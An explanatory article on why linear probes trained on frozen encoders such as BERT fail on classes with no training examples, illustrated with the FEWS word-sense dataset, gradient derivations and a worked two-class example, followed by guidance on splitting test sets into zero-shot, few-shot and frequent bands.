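# Classifiers on frozen encoders and classes with no training examples: why they fail and how to test for it

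## Frozen encoders, linear probes and labels without examples

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the output of a large pretrained model without changing the model. Probes take little compute to train and can be fairly accurate after only a few labelled examples per class, but they can fail completely on a class with none. In *FEWS*, Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer (2021) trained a probe on the language model BERT to pick the right dictionary meaning for a word in a sentence. The probe was right about 72% of the time when the correct meaning had a few examples in the training data, and 0.00% of the time when it had none. Random guessing would have done better, since the test words had between five and six possible meanings on average.

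To see where the zero comes from, it helps to know what a probe takes in and what it puts out.

### From a word to a vector

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder behind the result above, a Google network with 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with its own vector, and each of the network's 12 layers recomputes every vector using the vectors of the other tokens, both to the left and to the right. The last layer produces one vector of 768 numbers per token. Because this vector depends on the surrounding words, "plant" gets a different vector in a sentence about a factory than in a sentence about a garden. When BERT splits a word into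 several pieces, *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2020) averages the pieces' vectors. For a whole document, people commonly use the vector of a special marker that BERT puts at the start of every text.

BERT learned from 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, mainly by predicting hidden words from the rest of the text. It was given no list of word meanings, but the best guess for a hidden word depends on what the surrounding words mean in that context, and some of this information ends up in the vectors. Blevins and Zettlemoyer cite earlier work in which classifiers on BERT's unmodified vectors competed with the best specialised systems for telling word meanings apart.

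Two common ways to use a pretrained encoder for a new task are to fine-tune it or to freeze it. Fine-tuning trains all of its weights further on labelled examples of that task. Freezing leaves the weights unchanged and trains only a new part on top.

One reason to freeze an encoder is to save computation. A frozen encoder always gives the same vector for the same input, so one can run it once over the training data, store the vectors and train any number of small classifiers on them. For BERT the saving is modest, as Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's specialised AI machines to fine-tune the model for any of their results. The saving matters more for language models with many billions of weights. Freezing doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer fine-tuned BERT as an ordinary classifier of word meanings, it did no better than the frozen version,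 and the same was true of the other encoders they tried.

The other reason is measurement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to each layer of a network to find out what that layer makes available. They compare probes to thermometers, which report a temperature without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, a probe on the raw input got 99% of its answers wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, so a probe's score measures only how easily a linear classifier can extract that information.

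Researchers now use probes in this way on much larger models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach back to brain imaging, where scientists used similar classifiers to decode what a person's brain activity represents. It describes a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. *LPASS* (2025) mentions other uses, including studying how models represent computer code and reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Many of these probes have only a few classes, such as "true" and "false", and researchers can collect plenty of examples for each. That is much harder when a probe is used as a working classifier with thousands of classes.

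### The linear probe

A linear probe has a fixed list of classes. For each class k it holds a class weight vector w_k, which is as long as the encoder's output, and a single number b_k, called the bias. Given the vector h of some input, the score of class k is

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

The raised dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers in w_k by the number in the same position in h and adds up the results. A class gets a high score when its weight vector points in much the same direction as the input vector. Some versions leave out the bias. *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification* (2023), for instance, writes the standard document classifier on top of BERT as softmax(Wh), where the rows of W are the class weight vectors.

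Softmax is the function that turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of class k = exp(score_k) / (exp(score_1) + exp(score_2) + … + exp(score_K))

where K is the number of classes. With three classes that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the classes stays the same, and the probe's answer is simply the class with the highest score. But because the probabilities must add up to 100%, a class can only gain at the expense of the others.

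Training usually measures how wrong the probe is with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the class with 67% is correct, and 2.41 if the class with 9% is correct. Training gradually adjusts the weight vectors and biases to lower the average loss over the labelled examples, while the encoder stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so there are no local minima for training to get stuck in. Poor results from a probe are therefore seldom due to its starting weights.

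### Word senses as classes

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. For example, "matrix", a word discussed in *FEWS*, can mean a rectangular arrangement of numbers in mathematics or a grid of components in electronics. If a sentence describes a matrix of wires with a transistor at each crossing, the system should choose the electronic sense.

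A sense's gloss is its dictionary definition. The label inventory is the full list of senses, across all words, that may be a correct answer, and researchers usually take it from a dictionary. *FEWS* uses Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write online, and many other datasets use WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The candidate set for an input is the small part of the inventory that contains the senses of the word in question. Blevins and Zettlemoyer define the task as a function f(w, c) = s, which takes a word w and its context c and returns a sense s from S_w, the candidate set of w.

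A linear probe for this task treats every sense in the inventory as a class with its own weight vector. For the word "matrix", the probe in Blevins and colleagues masks out every sense that doesn't belong to "matrix" and chooses among the rest. SemCor, the largest collection of English text in which people have labelled each word's sense by hand, covers 33,362 senses. With 768 weights per sense, a probe for all of them has about 25.6 million weights, nearly a quarter as many as BERT.

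Image and document classifiers usually have no dictionary to narrow down the answer, so their candidate set is the whole inventory. For example, a classifier that sorts questions into ten topics always chooses among all ten. Otherwise the set-up is the same, with a vector for the image or document instead of the word.

### Why some classes have no examples

SemCor has 226,036 labelled examples, almost seven for each sense it covers, but it is still far from covering every sense. Blevins and Zettlemoyer give the example of "plant", which has ten senses in the inventory. Two of them account for 90% of the word's appearances in SemCor, and five never appear.

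Like the senses of "plant", word senses in general follow a steep frequency curve, often called Zipfian after the linguist George Zipf. A few senses are very common, and many are rare. Labelling more ordinary text is a slow way to collect examples of the rare senses, because most of the new examples will belong to senses that already have plenty.

Blevins and colleagues tried to avoid the skew toward common senses by collecting the example sentences that Wiktionary's volunteers attach to individual senses, common or not. Their dataset has examples for 71,391 senses of 35,416 words, more than twice as many senses as SemCor covers, but only 53% of the senses that Wiktionary lists for those words.

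Words also gain new senses. No twentieth-century corpus could contain "like" in the sense of clicking a button to like a friend's post. An editor can add such a sense to a dictionary by writing a one-line definition, but someone has to find and label sentences to produce training examples. The sense inventory therefore tends to grow faster than the training data, and a sense without examples will normally still have a gloss.

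The same gap exists for images. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling observe in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009) that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of objects, but very few of them have annotated image collections.

A class is seen if it has at least one labelled training example and unseen if it has none. A good test set separates the two, with a few-shot split for items whose correct class has a few training examples and a zero-shot split for items whose correct class is unseen.

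### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Unfortunately, "zero-shot" has come to mean several things, and results under one meaning say little about the others.

For probes, a *class* is zero-shot if the training data contain no labelled example of it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual meaning in computer vision. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) distinguishes two versions for text. In the milder one, some classes have training examples and others don't, and the system must choose among all of them. The paper's test of this version uses questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, with five topics for training and ten for testing. In the stricter version, no class has any examples. Only the milder version applies to an ordinary linear probe, because training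 one requires labelled examples of some classes.

Other researchers call a *task* zero-shot if the model had no training on that kind of task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) sorts 62 text datasets into twelve groups by type of task, trains a language model to follow instructions on all groups but one, and tests it on the group left out. Radford and colleagues use the term similarly broadly, for datasets that their image model CLIP was not trained on.

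A *prompt* is zero-shot if it contains an instruction but no worked examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the language model GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with several, usually 10 to 100. They warned that the related term "zero-shot transfer" was "potentially ambiguous", because people used it for models that were given examples in the prompt.

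A model can be zero-shot in one of these senses but not in another. If a language model gets a zero-shot prompt about the senses of "plant", its training data may have included the dictionary entry, with example sentences. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs without training on any of its labelled images. But CLIP's makers had gathered 400 million captioned pictures by searching for 500,000 terms, including all the entries in WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its categories. CLIP's training data therefore very probably included captioned pictures of most of the things it was tested on. From here on, "zero-shot" refers only to classes without labelled training examples.

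Work on that problem began under other names. *Importance of Semantic Representation* (Chang, Ratinov and colleagues, 2008) sorted documents using only the names of the categories, an approach it called dataless classification. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) studied zero-data learning on written characters and in drug discovery. The name "zero-shot learning" arrived in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009), which used brain scans to tell which of two words a person was thinking about. Its predictions were right 81% of the time, although neither word had appeared in training.

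All of these methods used something besides labelled examples. Chang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to compare each document with the category names. Palatucci and colleagues had people answer 218 questions about every word, such as whether you can hold the thing in your hand. An ordinary linear probe has no input for such information, so it can't use a dictionary's gloss for an unseen sense, even when the gloss is clear.

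## Why the probe does not predict a class it never saw

A linear probe can have a weight vector for an unseen class. If its builder includes every dictionary sense when setting up the linear layer, a sense without examples still gets a score for each input, and the scoring formula allows that score to be the highest. Training makes this unlikely because every training example lowers the score an unseen class would get on similar inputs, and none raises it.

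### What one training step does

For a given training example, let y_k be 1 if class k is the correct answer and 0 if it isn't, and let p_k be the probability that the probe gives to class k. If c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log p_c = −score_c + log(exp(score_1) + … + exp(score_K))

Raising score_k by a tiny amount changes this loss by p_k − y_k times that amount. The score itself is w_k · h + b_k, so it changes with the weight vector in proportion to h and with the bias in proportion to 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size η, called the learning rate, one example therefore changes the probe as follows:

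w_k ← w_k + η (y_k − p_k) h

b_k ← b_k + η (y_k − p_k)

In practice, training averages these changes over many examples before taking a step.

For the correct class, y_k − p_k is positive, so the step adds a portion of h to the weight vector and pulls it toward the example. For every other class, y_k − p_k is negative, so the step subtracts a portion of h and pushes the vector away. In each pass through the data, a sense with two training examples gets two pulls and a push from every other example, while a sense with no examples gets only pushes. These pushes weaken as the sense's probability falls, but they never stop completely because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero.

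*MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives the same split into pulls and pushes for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model on their own data. A device may have no examples of some classes. For those classes "only pushing exists", so their weight vectors get less accurate the longer that device trains. The paper modifies the softmax to limit how far a device can change the weights of classes it lacks. This helps because some other device has the missing examples. An ordinary probe has no source of examples for an unseen class, so weaker pushes would only leave that class's weights closer to their arbitrary starting values.

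### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces vectors of two numbers. Class A has one training example, at (1, 0), and class B has one at (0, 1). Class C has none, but its inputs lie near (0.7, 0.7), between the other two. All weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and we ignore the biases for now.

At the start every score is zero, so each class has a probability of 1/3. Averaging over the two examples, one step gives

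w_A = ½ [(1 − 1/3)(1, 0) + (0 − 1/3)(0, 1)] = (1/3, −1/6)

w_B = ½ [(0 − 1/3)(1, 0) + (1 − 1/3)(0, 1)] = (−1/6, 1/3)

w_C = ½ [(0 − 1/3)(1, 0) + (0 − 1/3)(0, 1)] = (−1/6, −1/6)

A typical C input lies at (0.7, 0.7). Its score is −0.23 for C and 0.12 for both A and B, so the probe predicts A or B. More training widens the gap. After a second step, the scores are −0.43 for C and 0.21 for A and B. Adding biases would also widen it, giving scores of −0.57 for C and 0.28 for A and B after the first step.

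The encoder doesn't cause this failure, because it separates C inputs from A and B inputs. If we add a single training example of C at (0.7, 0.7) and redo the first step from zero, averaging over three examples, the weight vectors become about (0.14, −0.19) for A, (−0.19, 0.14) for B and (0.04, 0.04) for C. The same input now scores 0.06 for C and −0.03 for both A and B, so the probe predicts C. It also still classifies A and B correctly. This is an easy case, because the test input is at the same point as the training example, but it shows how a probe can do well on classes with one or two examples and still fail on classes with none.

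### When an unseen class can still win

Despite the pushes, C can still get the highest score on some inputs. With the weights from the first step, before C had an example, an input at (−1, −1) scores 1/3 for C and −1/6 for A and B. The probe would label it C, even though the input has nothing to do with C.

A short calculation shows which inputs an unseen class can win. In the first step all probabilities are equal, so every example that belongs to neither A nor C pushes their two weight vectors by the same amount. Subtracting one from the other leaves only what A gained from its own examples:

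w_A − w_C = (η / N) × (sum of A's training vectors)

where N is the number of training examples. After one step, C can beat A only on inputs whose dot product with that sum is negative, and it must beat every other seen competitor in the same way. In other words, an unseen class wins only the inputs that point away from the examples of all its seen competitors. The input (−1, −1) does, and (0.7, 0.7) does not. With biases an input has to point away even more strongly. At (−1, −1) the three classes would tie, and C would win only further out, for example at (−2, −2).

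In later steps the probabilities differ and the formula is no longer exact. A seen class that scores well on other classes' examples also gets stronger pushes from them, which can eat into its lead. But the unseen class's weights still end up pointing away from the data. Many people train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty has strength λ and covers the biases as well, the best weights for an unseen class are

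w_C = −(1/λ) × (average of p_C h over the training examples)

In a fully trained probe of this kind, the weight vector for an unseen class is a weighted average of the training vectors with the sign reversed. It doesn't depend on the starting weights, and when softmax runs over all classes, it is the same for every unseen class. The probe therefore can't tell one unseen class from another.

With some image encoders, a probe can never predict an unseen class. ResNet networks, for example, end with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the vectors people usually take from them contain no negative numbers and no two of them have a negative dot product. If a probe's weights start at zero, plain gradient descent then gives an unseen class a negative score on every image. Each update also keeps the sum of the scores for any image at zero, because the values of y_k − p_k add up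 to zero for each example. At least one seen class must therefore have a positive score, which is higher than the score of any unseen class.

### The shared direction of contextual vectors

Vectors from text encoders do contain negative numbers, so finding out whether they point away from each other takes measurement. This is usually done with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If BERT's vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity of random pairs would be 0, and with 768 numbers per vector, almost every pair would fall between −0.11 and 0.11.

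The actual averages are much higher. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the similarity between the vectors that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 produce for randomly chosen words from different sentences. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context, and close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found an average of 0.37 over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens for BERT's last layer, which supplies the vectors for the word-sense probes.

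In BERT's last layer, one of the 768 numbers accounts for 69% of that average similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel call such numbers "rogue dimensions". They are far from zero for words in general, regardless of meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five most influential dimensions, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models they tested.

If even one large component is roughly the same in every input vector, it adds roughly the same amount to a class's score on every input, so it works like a second bias in the probe. Each training example lowers this amount for the unseen classes. New inputs contain the component too, so it lowers an unseen class's score even on inputs that belong to that class.

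Average cosine similarity largely reflects how far the centre of the data lies from zero, as *IsoScore* (2021) points out. This makes it a poor measure of how evenly the vectors are spread, because subtracting the mean from every vector brings the average down to about 0 even if the points are otherwise very unevenly distributed. But we use it here to measure the centre's distance from zero, which matters because a probe computes its scores with dot products, and these also depend on where zero is.

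Subtracting the mean would not help the unseen classes. The training vectors in centred data add up to zero, so no input can have a negative dot product with every seen class's vector sum at once. After the first step, an unseen class could therefore never score higher than every seen class.

The result is less certain when the probe chooses only among one word's senses, because an unseen sense can score highest if the input points away from just the few seen senses of that word. But vectors for a word's different uses are usually related. Ethayarajh found that vectors for the same word in different sentences are more alike than vectors for different words, although the difference shrinks in higher layers. A sentence with an unseen sense of "plant" will therefore tend to produce a vector on the same side as the seen senses of "plant", even after centring removes the component that all words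 share. Centring also doesn't change the biases, which training keeps lowering for unseen classes.

Newer encoders vary a lot in how similar their vectors are to one another. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) passed the vocabulary of several text-embedding models through all their layers and compared the resulting vectors. The average similarity was 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, 0.54 for gte-large-en-v1.5 and 0.85 for KaLM-v1.5. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that transformers have a stronger shared direction than state-space models, which read a text by updating a running summary of it. This is true even of Pythia, a transformer family whose shared direction is fairly weak.

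The result also depends on which of the model's vectors the probe uses. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gave ten sentences on unrelated topics to Mamba, a state-space model, and found that its final running summaries had an average similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens in each sentence gave much more distinct vectors, with a similarity of 0.453. Anyone building a probe can easily run this check on their own vectors, and probably should before relying on results from BERT.

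Researchers still disagree about where the shared direction comes from. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations that include the effects of rare words on training, the grammatical structure of language and the attention mechanism. It also cites work suggesting that a perfectly even spread doesn't always go together with the well-separated clusters that a linear classifier needs. The shared direction may therefore be partly a side effect of something useful. The derivation above doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

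### The same push in language models

These pushes are directly observable in the output layer of a language model. The layer resembles a very large probe with one class for every token in the vocabulary, and it is also trained with softmax and cross-entropy loss. Some of these tokens never, or almost never, appear as the correct next token in the training data.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes a method for finding tokens that were rare or absent in a language model's training data. Its reasoning is that these tokens all get similar updates during training, so their output vectors should end up sharing a direction that lets the model reliably give them very negative scores. The method therefore starts with tokens known to be unused and looks for others whose output vectors are close to theirs.

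Google's Gemma 3 models show the expected crowding. Their vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, of which 99 are deliberately unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared these with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens and found that, in all four model sizes, the unused tokens' vectors were more similar to one another than the ordinary tokens' vectors were. The crowding also slowed later learning. The smallest model took about 5,000 training steps to reach roughly 90% accuracy on logic problems that used these tokens as symbols, compared with fewer than 500 when the symbols were adjectives or letters.

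Training sometimes pulls a rare token's vector toward a context, but far more often pushes it away. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) isolates the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens' vectors away from contexts in which a more common token is correct. It found that these vectors deteriorate first and then affect the rest, and that freezing them during training reduces the problem for all tokens. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a token's output probability is closely related to its vector's position along one direction shared by all tokens, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

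This evidence is indirect for probes because a language model's encoder is trained together with its output layer. Unlike a frozen encoder, it can adapt to make unused tokens easier to rule out. The language-model results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the push than for its size.

### Three output layers and what they predict

How badly a probe does on unseen classes also depends on which classes the softmax includes during training. For word senses, three set-ups are common, and they lead to different predictions.

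| Output layer | Unseen sense of a word that has training examples | Unseen sense of a word that has none |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the whole inventory | Close to zero | About chance |
| Softmax over the word's candidate set | Close to zero | About chance |
| Layer with only the senses in the training labels | Exactly zero | Exactly zero |

With a softmax over the whole inventory, every training sentence lowers the score of every unseen sense, whichever word the sentence is about. Wiktionary lists about 134,000 senses for the words in the *FEWS* dataset, so each sense starts with a probability of around 1 in 134,000. The gradients for unseen senses are therefore tiny, and plain gradient descent would barely change their weights. Blevins and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam, a tiny gradient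 that always has the same direction can move a weight about as far per step as a large one.

If a word has no training examples, training adjusts the weights for all of its senses in nearly the same way. The small random weights that training usually starts with then determine which sense the probe predicts, so accuracy should be about chance.

With a softmax over the candidate set, only sentences that contain a word push down its unseen senses, but each push is much stronger. "Plant" has ten senses, so each starts with a probability of around 10%, and every training sentence with "plant" pushes down all five of the senses that never appear in SemCor. If a word is missing from the training data, the weights of its senses stay at their random starting values, and accuracy is again near chance. Blevins and Zettlemoyer train their probe this way, but for a word that isn't in the training data,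 they fall back on the sense that WordNet lists first.

The remaining set-up is easy to create by accident, because a program may build its list of classes from the labels in the training data. An unseen sense then has no weight vector and no score, so the probe cannot predict it. Accuracy on unseen senses is exactly zero for any encoder.

Blevins and colleagues describe a softmax over the whole Wiktionary inventory, but their score of exactly 0.00 fits better with an output layer that covers only the training labels. The larger training set contains only 31,937 of the dataset's 35,416 words. The other 3,479 occur only in the development and test sets, where they must belong to zero-shot items, since the few-shot items all have examples in training. For such a word every candidate is unseen, so a probe with weights for all of them has to choose an unseen sense, and some of those choices should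 be right by luck. With between five and six candidates per word, we would expect roughly 600 correct answers among the 10,000 zero-shot items in the two sets, but the probe got none. The pushes would probably have kept accuracy low, but they can't explain a score of exactly zero. The most likely explanation is that the unseen senses were never available as answers, or that the scoring counted all such items as wrong.

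### Why a better learner would not help

The argument so far is about linear layers with softmax. A different kind of classifier might avoid the pushes, but it would still have a limit shared by every method that learns from the same data.

Suppose two unseen senses of "plant" are an actor whom a theatre has placed in the audience and a piece of evidence that someone has hidden for others to find. The label inventory lists them only as sense 7 and sense 8, without glosses, so either number could belong to either sense. Because neither sense occurs in the training data, the data are identical under both numberings, and any learner must produce the same classifier, which gives the same answer to a sentence about the actor. If it answers "sense 7" or "sense 8", it is right under one numbering and wrong under the other, so its accuracy averages 50% over the two. If it answers with one of the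 seen senses, it is wrong under both.

The same reasoning works for any number of unseen classes. With m of them, there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways to assign the names. For a given input from an unseen class, each of the m names is correct in (m − 1)! of these assignments, or 1/m of them. Accuracy on unseen classes, averaged over all the assignments, is therefore at most 1/m. A learner that makes random choices does no better, because the argument applies to each outcome of those choices.

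A larger encoder doesn't change this limit, and neither do fine-tuning or unlabelled sentences. With enough unlabelled sentences, a program might sort the uses of "plant" into groups and separate the actor from the evidence, but it couldn't tell which group is sense 7. The limit is an average, so a learner can beat it by luck in a particular case. It can also do much worse than 1/m, as a probe does when it keeps choosing seen classes. Removing the pushes could at best bring the probe up to chance.

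The argument depends on the names carrying no information, but in practice they sometimes do. WordNet lists a word's most common sense first, so the label "sense 1" indicates frequency, and the fallback in Blevins and Zettlemoyer uses this. The dictionary also specifies which word a sense belongs to, so m is the number of unseen senses of one word rather than the tens of thousands in the whole inventory.

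There is also an exception when only one candidate is unseen, because m is then 1 and the limit of 1/m rules nothing out. A classifier can succeed by elimination, choosing the unseen class when an input resembles none of the seen ones. In the two-dimensional example, one could add the rule "answer C if the cosine similarity to both training examples is below 0.9". The input at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, so the rule classifies it correctly without any examples of C.

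An ordinary probe doesn't work by elimination, because it gives C its highest scores far out on the opposite side of the training data instead of in the gap between A and B. Elimination also needs a complete list of classes, since otherwise it would label anything unfamiliar as C. With two unseen classes, it can only narrow the answer to those two, and the choice between them is a guess. This limits its use for word senses, because the average word in *FEWS* has nearly four senses in Wiktionary, and more than two of them have no training example.

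In general, someone has to supply information that connects each unseen class to its inputs. A labelled example does this, and so can a gloss, a list of attributes or the class's place in a hierarchy. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning The Seen and Unseen* (Thong and Snoek, 2020) uses frozen image vectors and represents each bird species by 312 attributes of its colour, pattern and shape. A program can compare these attributes with the picture, so two unseen species are no longer interchangeable. Making a probe's class weights from such descriptions also connects unseen classes to their inputs.

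A system that reads handwriting can use spelling to recognize words it never saw in training. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (Chew, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that maps a picture of a handwritten word to a list of numbers and looks for the word whose spelling gives the most similar list. It correctly read about 77% of words that were not in its training data, compared with 93% of those that were. To narrow the gap, Chew and colleagues added classifiers that first decide whether the word was in the training data. If they decide that it wasn't, the system searches only among the unseen words. This improved accuracy on unseen words by more than 20% in relative terms over established methods.

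## How to split a test set by training frequency

An ordinary test set can easily hide this failure. If one test item in fifty belongs to an unseen class, a classifier that gets all of those items wrong loses only two percentage points of accuracy. Sorting the test items by how many training examples their correct class has, then scoring each group separately, reveals the failure. *FEWS* is a good dataset for learning this method because Blevins and colleagues built it to test rare and unseen word senses and report the size of every part.

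### Counting the examples of each class

The first step is to count the labelled training examples of each class. The total size of the training set is a poor guide to these counts. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) compares SemCor with OMSTI, a corpus that a program labelled with the help of Chinese translations. OMSTI has 911,134 labels, about four times as many as SemCor, but they cover only 3,730 senses, about a ninth as many as SemCor covers.

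The count should include all the labelled data the classifier learns from, and it should use the same labels as the classifier. Using the same labels matters when they form a hierarchy, as in the ICD system that hospitals use to code diagnoses and procedures. Rios and Kavuluru (2018), in *Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Multi-Label Learning for Structured Label Spaces*, add the parents of each code to a patient's report, so a general code has a training example whenever one of its subtypes does. In MIMIC-III, a collection of US hospital reports, they found 178 codes that occur in the evaluation data but not in training. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification*, used only the most specific codes, split the same collection differently and found 443. Any change to the labels or the split therefore requires a new count.

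### Reserving classes for the zero-shot split

It is usually better to reserve classes on purpose, by moving some of their examples to the test set and removing the rest from training, than to rely on classes that are missing from the training data by chance. There may be few such classes with examples to test on. Rios and Kavuluru's collection, for example, has no reports for more than half of the roughly 17,000 codes in its version of ICD, so nobody can use it to test a classifier on those codes.

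For *FEWS*, Blevins and colleagues extracted 254,506 labelled examples from Wiktionary, covering 148,333 senses. They set aside words with only one sense, which need no disambiguation. This left 121,459 examples of 71,391 senses. Most examples are quotations that volunteers found in existing texts, and the rest are short illustrations that editors wrote themselves. The division went as follows:

1. They drew 10,000 quotations for development and another 10,000 for testing. Within each set, every item has a different sense.
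2. Half of the items in each set have a sense that occurred only once in the unsplit data, apparently not counting illustrations. Moving that one quotation out of the training data makes the sense unseen, so these 5,000 items form the zero-shot split. The senses of the other 5,000 still have training examples, and these items form the few-shot split.
3. The remaining quotations became the standard training set, with 87,329 examples.
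4. An extended training set adds the editors' illustrations, except those for senses in the zero-shot splits.

The exception in the last step is easy to forget, and a single invented sentence would turn an unseen sense into a seen one. The published counts suggest that no unseen sense was given one. The extended training set covers 61,391 senses, exactly 10,000 fewer than the whole dataset, and the two zero-shot splits have 5,000 each. The match also means that no sense is in both splits. Blevins and colleagues offer the data and construction code for download, so anyone can repeat the check.

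Reserving rare classes for testing, as *FEWS* does, removes little training data. *Few-Shot Electronic Health Record Coding through Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) does something similar with hospital reports, using the 2,033 codes that occur more than 20 times for training and 3,335 rarer ones for testing. Such a split is fairly realistic, because classes without examples are usually rare. But rare classes may be harder for other reasons. In the *FEWS* test set, for instance, words in the zero-shot split have 5.49 possible senses on average, compared with 4.71 in the few-shot split. A cleaner comparison, which takes more work, is to train the probe twice, with and without the examples of some common classes, and test it on the same items both times.

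The seen classes should remain possible answers at test time, because a test that rules them out would hide the probe's preference for them. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) calls a test "generalized" if the classifier chooses among all classes rather than only the unseen ones. A generalized test also needs new items from the seen classes. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) gets these by training on 80% of the images of seen classes and testing on the remaining 20%.

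For word senses, one should also record whether the word occurs in the training data, because if it doesn't, an unseen sense has no seen senses to compete with. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report results for unseen words and unseen senses separately. The main *FEWS* results don't separate them, although at least a third of the zero-shot items are for words that never occur in training.

### Choosing the frequency bands

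The next step is to group the classes into bands by their number of training examples. Researchers who classify documents often use three bands: frequent, few-shot and zero-shot. *Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification on EU Legislation* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2019) introduced EURLEX57K, a set of 57,000 EU legal documents with topic labels, and set the boundary between frequent and few-shot topics at 50 training documents. In 2020, Chalkidis and colleagues set it at 5 for hospital codes and at 100 for Amazon's product categories.

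Image researchers often use bands from *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019), which calls classes many-shot if they have over 100 training images, medium-shot if they have 20 to 100, and few-shot if they have fewer than 20. *LIFT+* (2025) still uses these boundaries. The table shows how many classes fall into each band. The image counts are from *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020).

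| Dataset | Classes | No examples | Few examples | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURLEX57K | Topics of EU laws | 163 | 3,362 (1 to 50) | 746 (over 50) |
| MIMIC-III | Medical codes | 443 | 4,216 (1 to 5) | 4,112 (over 5) |
| AMAZON13K | Product categories | 579 | 10,581 (1 to 100) | 3,108 (over 100) |
| ImageNet-LT | Objects | 0 | 136 (under 20) | 473 (20 to 100) and 391 (over 100) |
| Places-LT | Scenes | 0 | 71 (under 20) | 162 (20 to 100) and 132 (over 100) |

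A class with 40 training examples is thus "few-shot" among EU topics and "frequent" among hospital codes. *FEWS* uses "few-shot" for much smaller numbers. In its standard training set, 60% of the senses occur only once, and senses have 1.65 examples on average. Senses in the few-shot development split have 2.06 training examples on average and 12 at most. Their average is higher, probably because a random draw of quotations favors senses with many quotations, and because a sense needs at least two quotations to qualify.

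For a linear probe, the most important boundary is between zero training examples and one, but many common test sets have no band for zero. Every class in ImageNet-LT has at least five training images, so a probe could do well in all three image bands and still fail on every unseen class. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* adds images of other classes to its tests, but the classifier only has to flag them as unknown, not name their class. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) defines its "rare" band for hospital codes as 0 to 100 training examples, so a low score in that band could come from unseen codes, few-shot codes or both. Giving zero its own band is safer, as is separating one example from two to five if there are enough items.

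The boundaries also need careful wording. For EURLEX57K, the 2019 definition leaves out topics with exactly 50 training documents, and the 2020 definition leaves out those with exactly one. The counts add up to all 4,271 topics in both cases, so these are probably errors in the wording.

A document with several labels can belong to several bands. Rios and Kavuluru include a report in every band for which it has a code and score each band separately. They use the bands only for evaluation and train on all codes together. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* instead assigns each report to the band of its rarest code.

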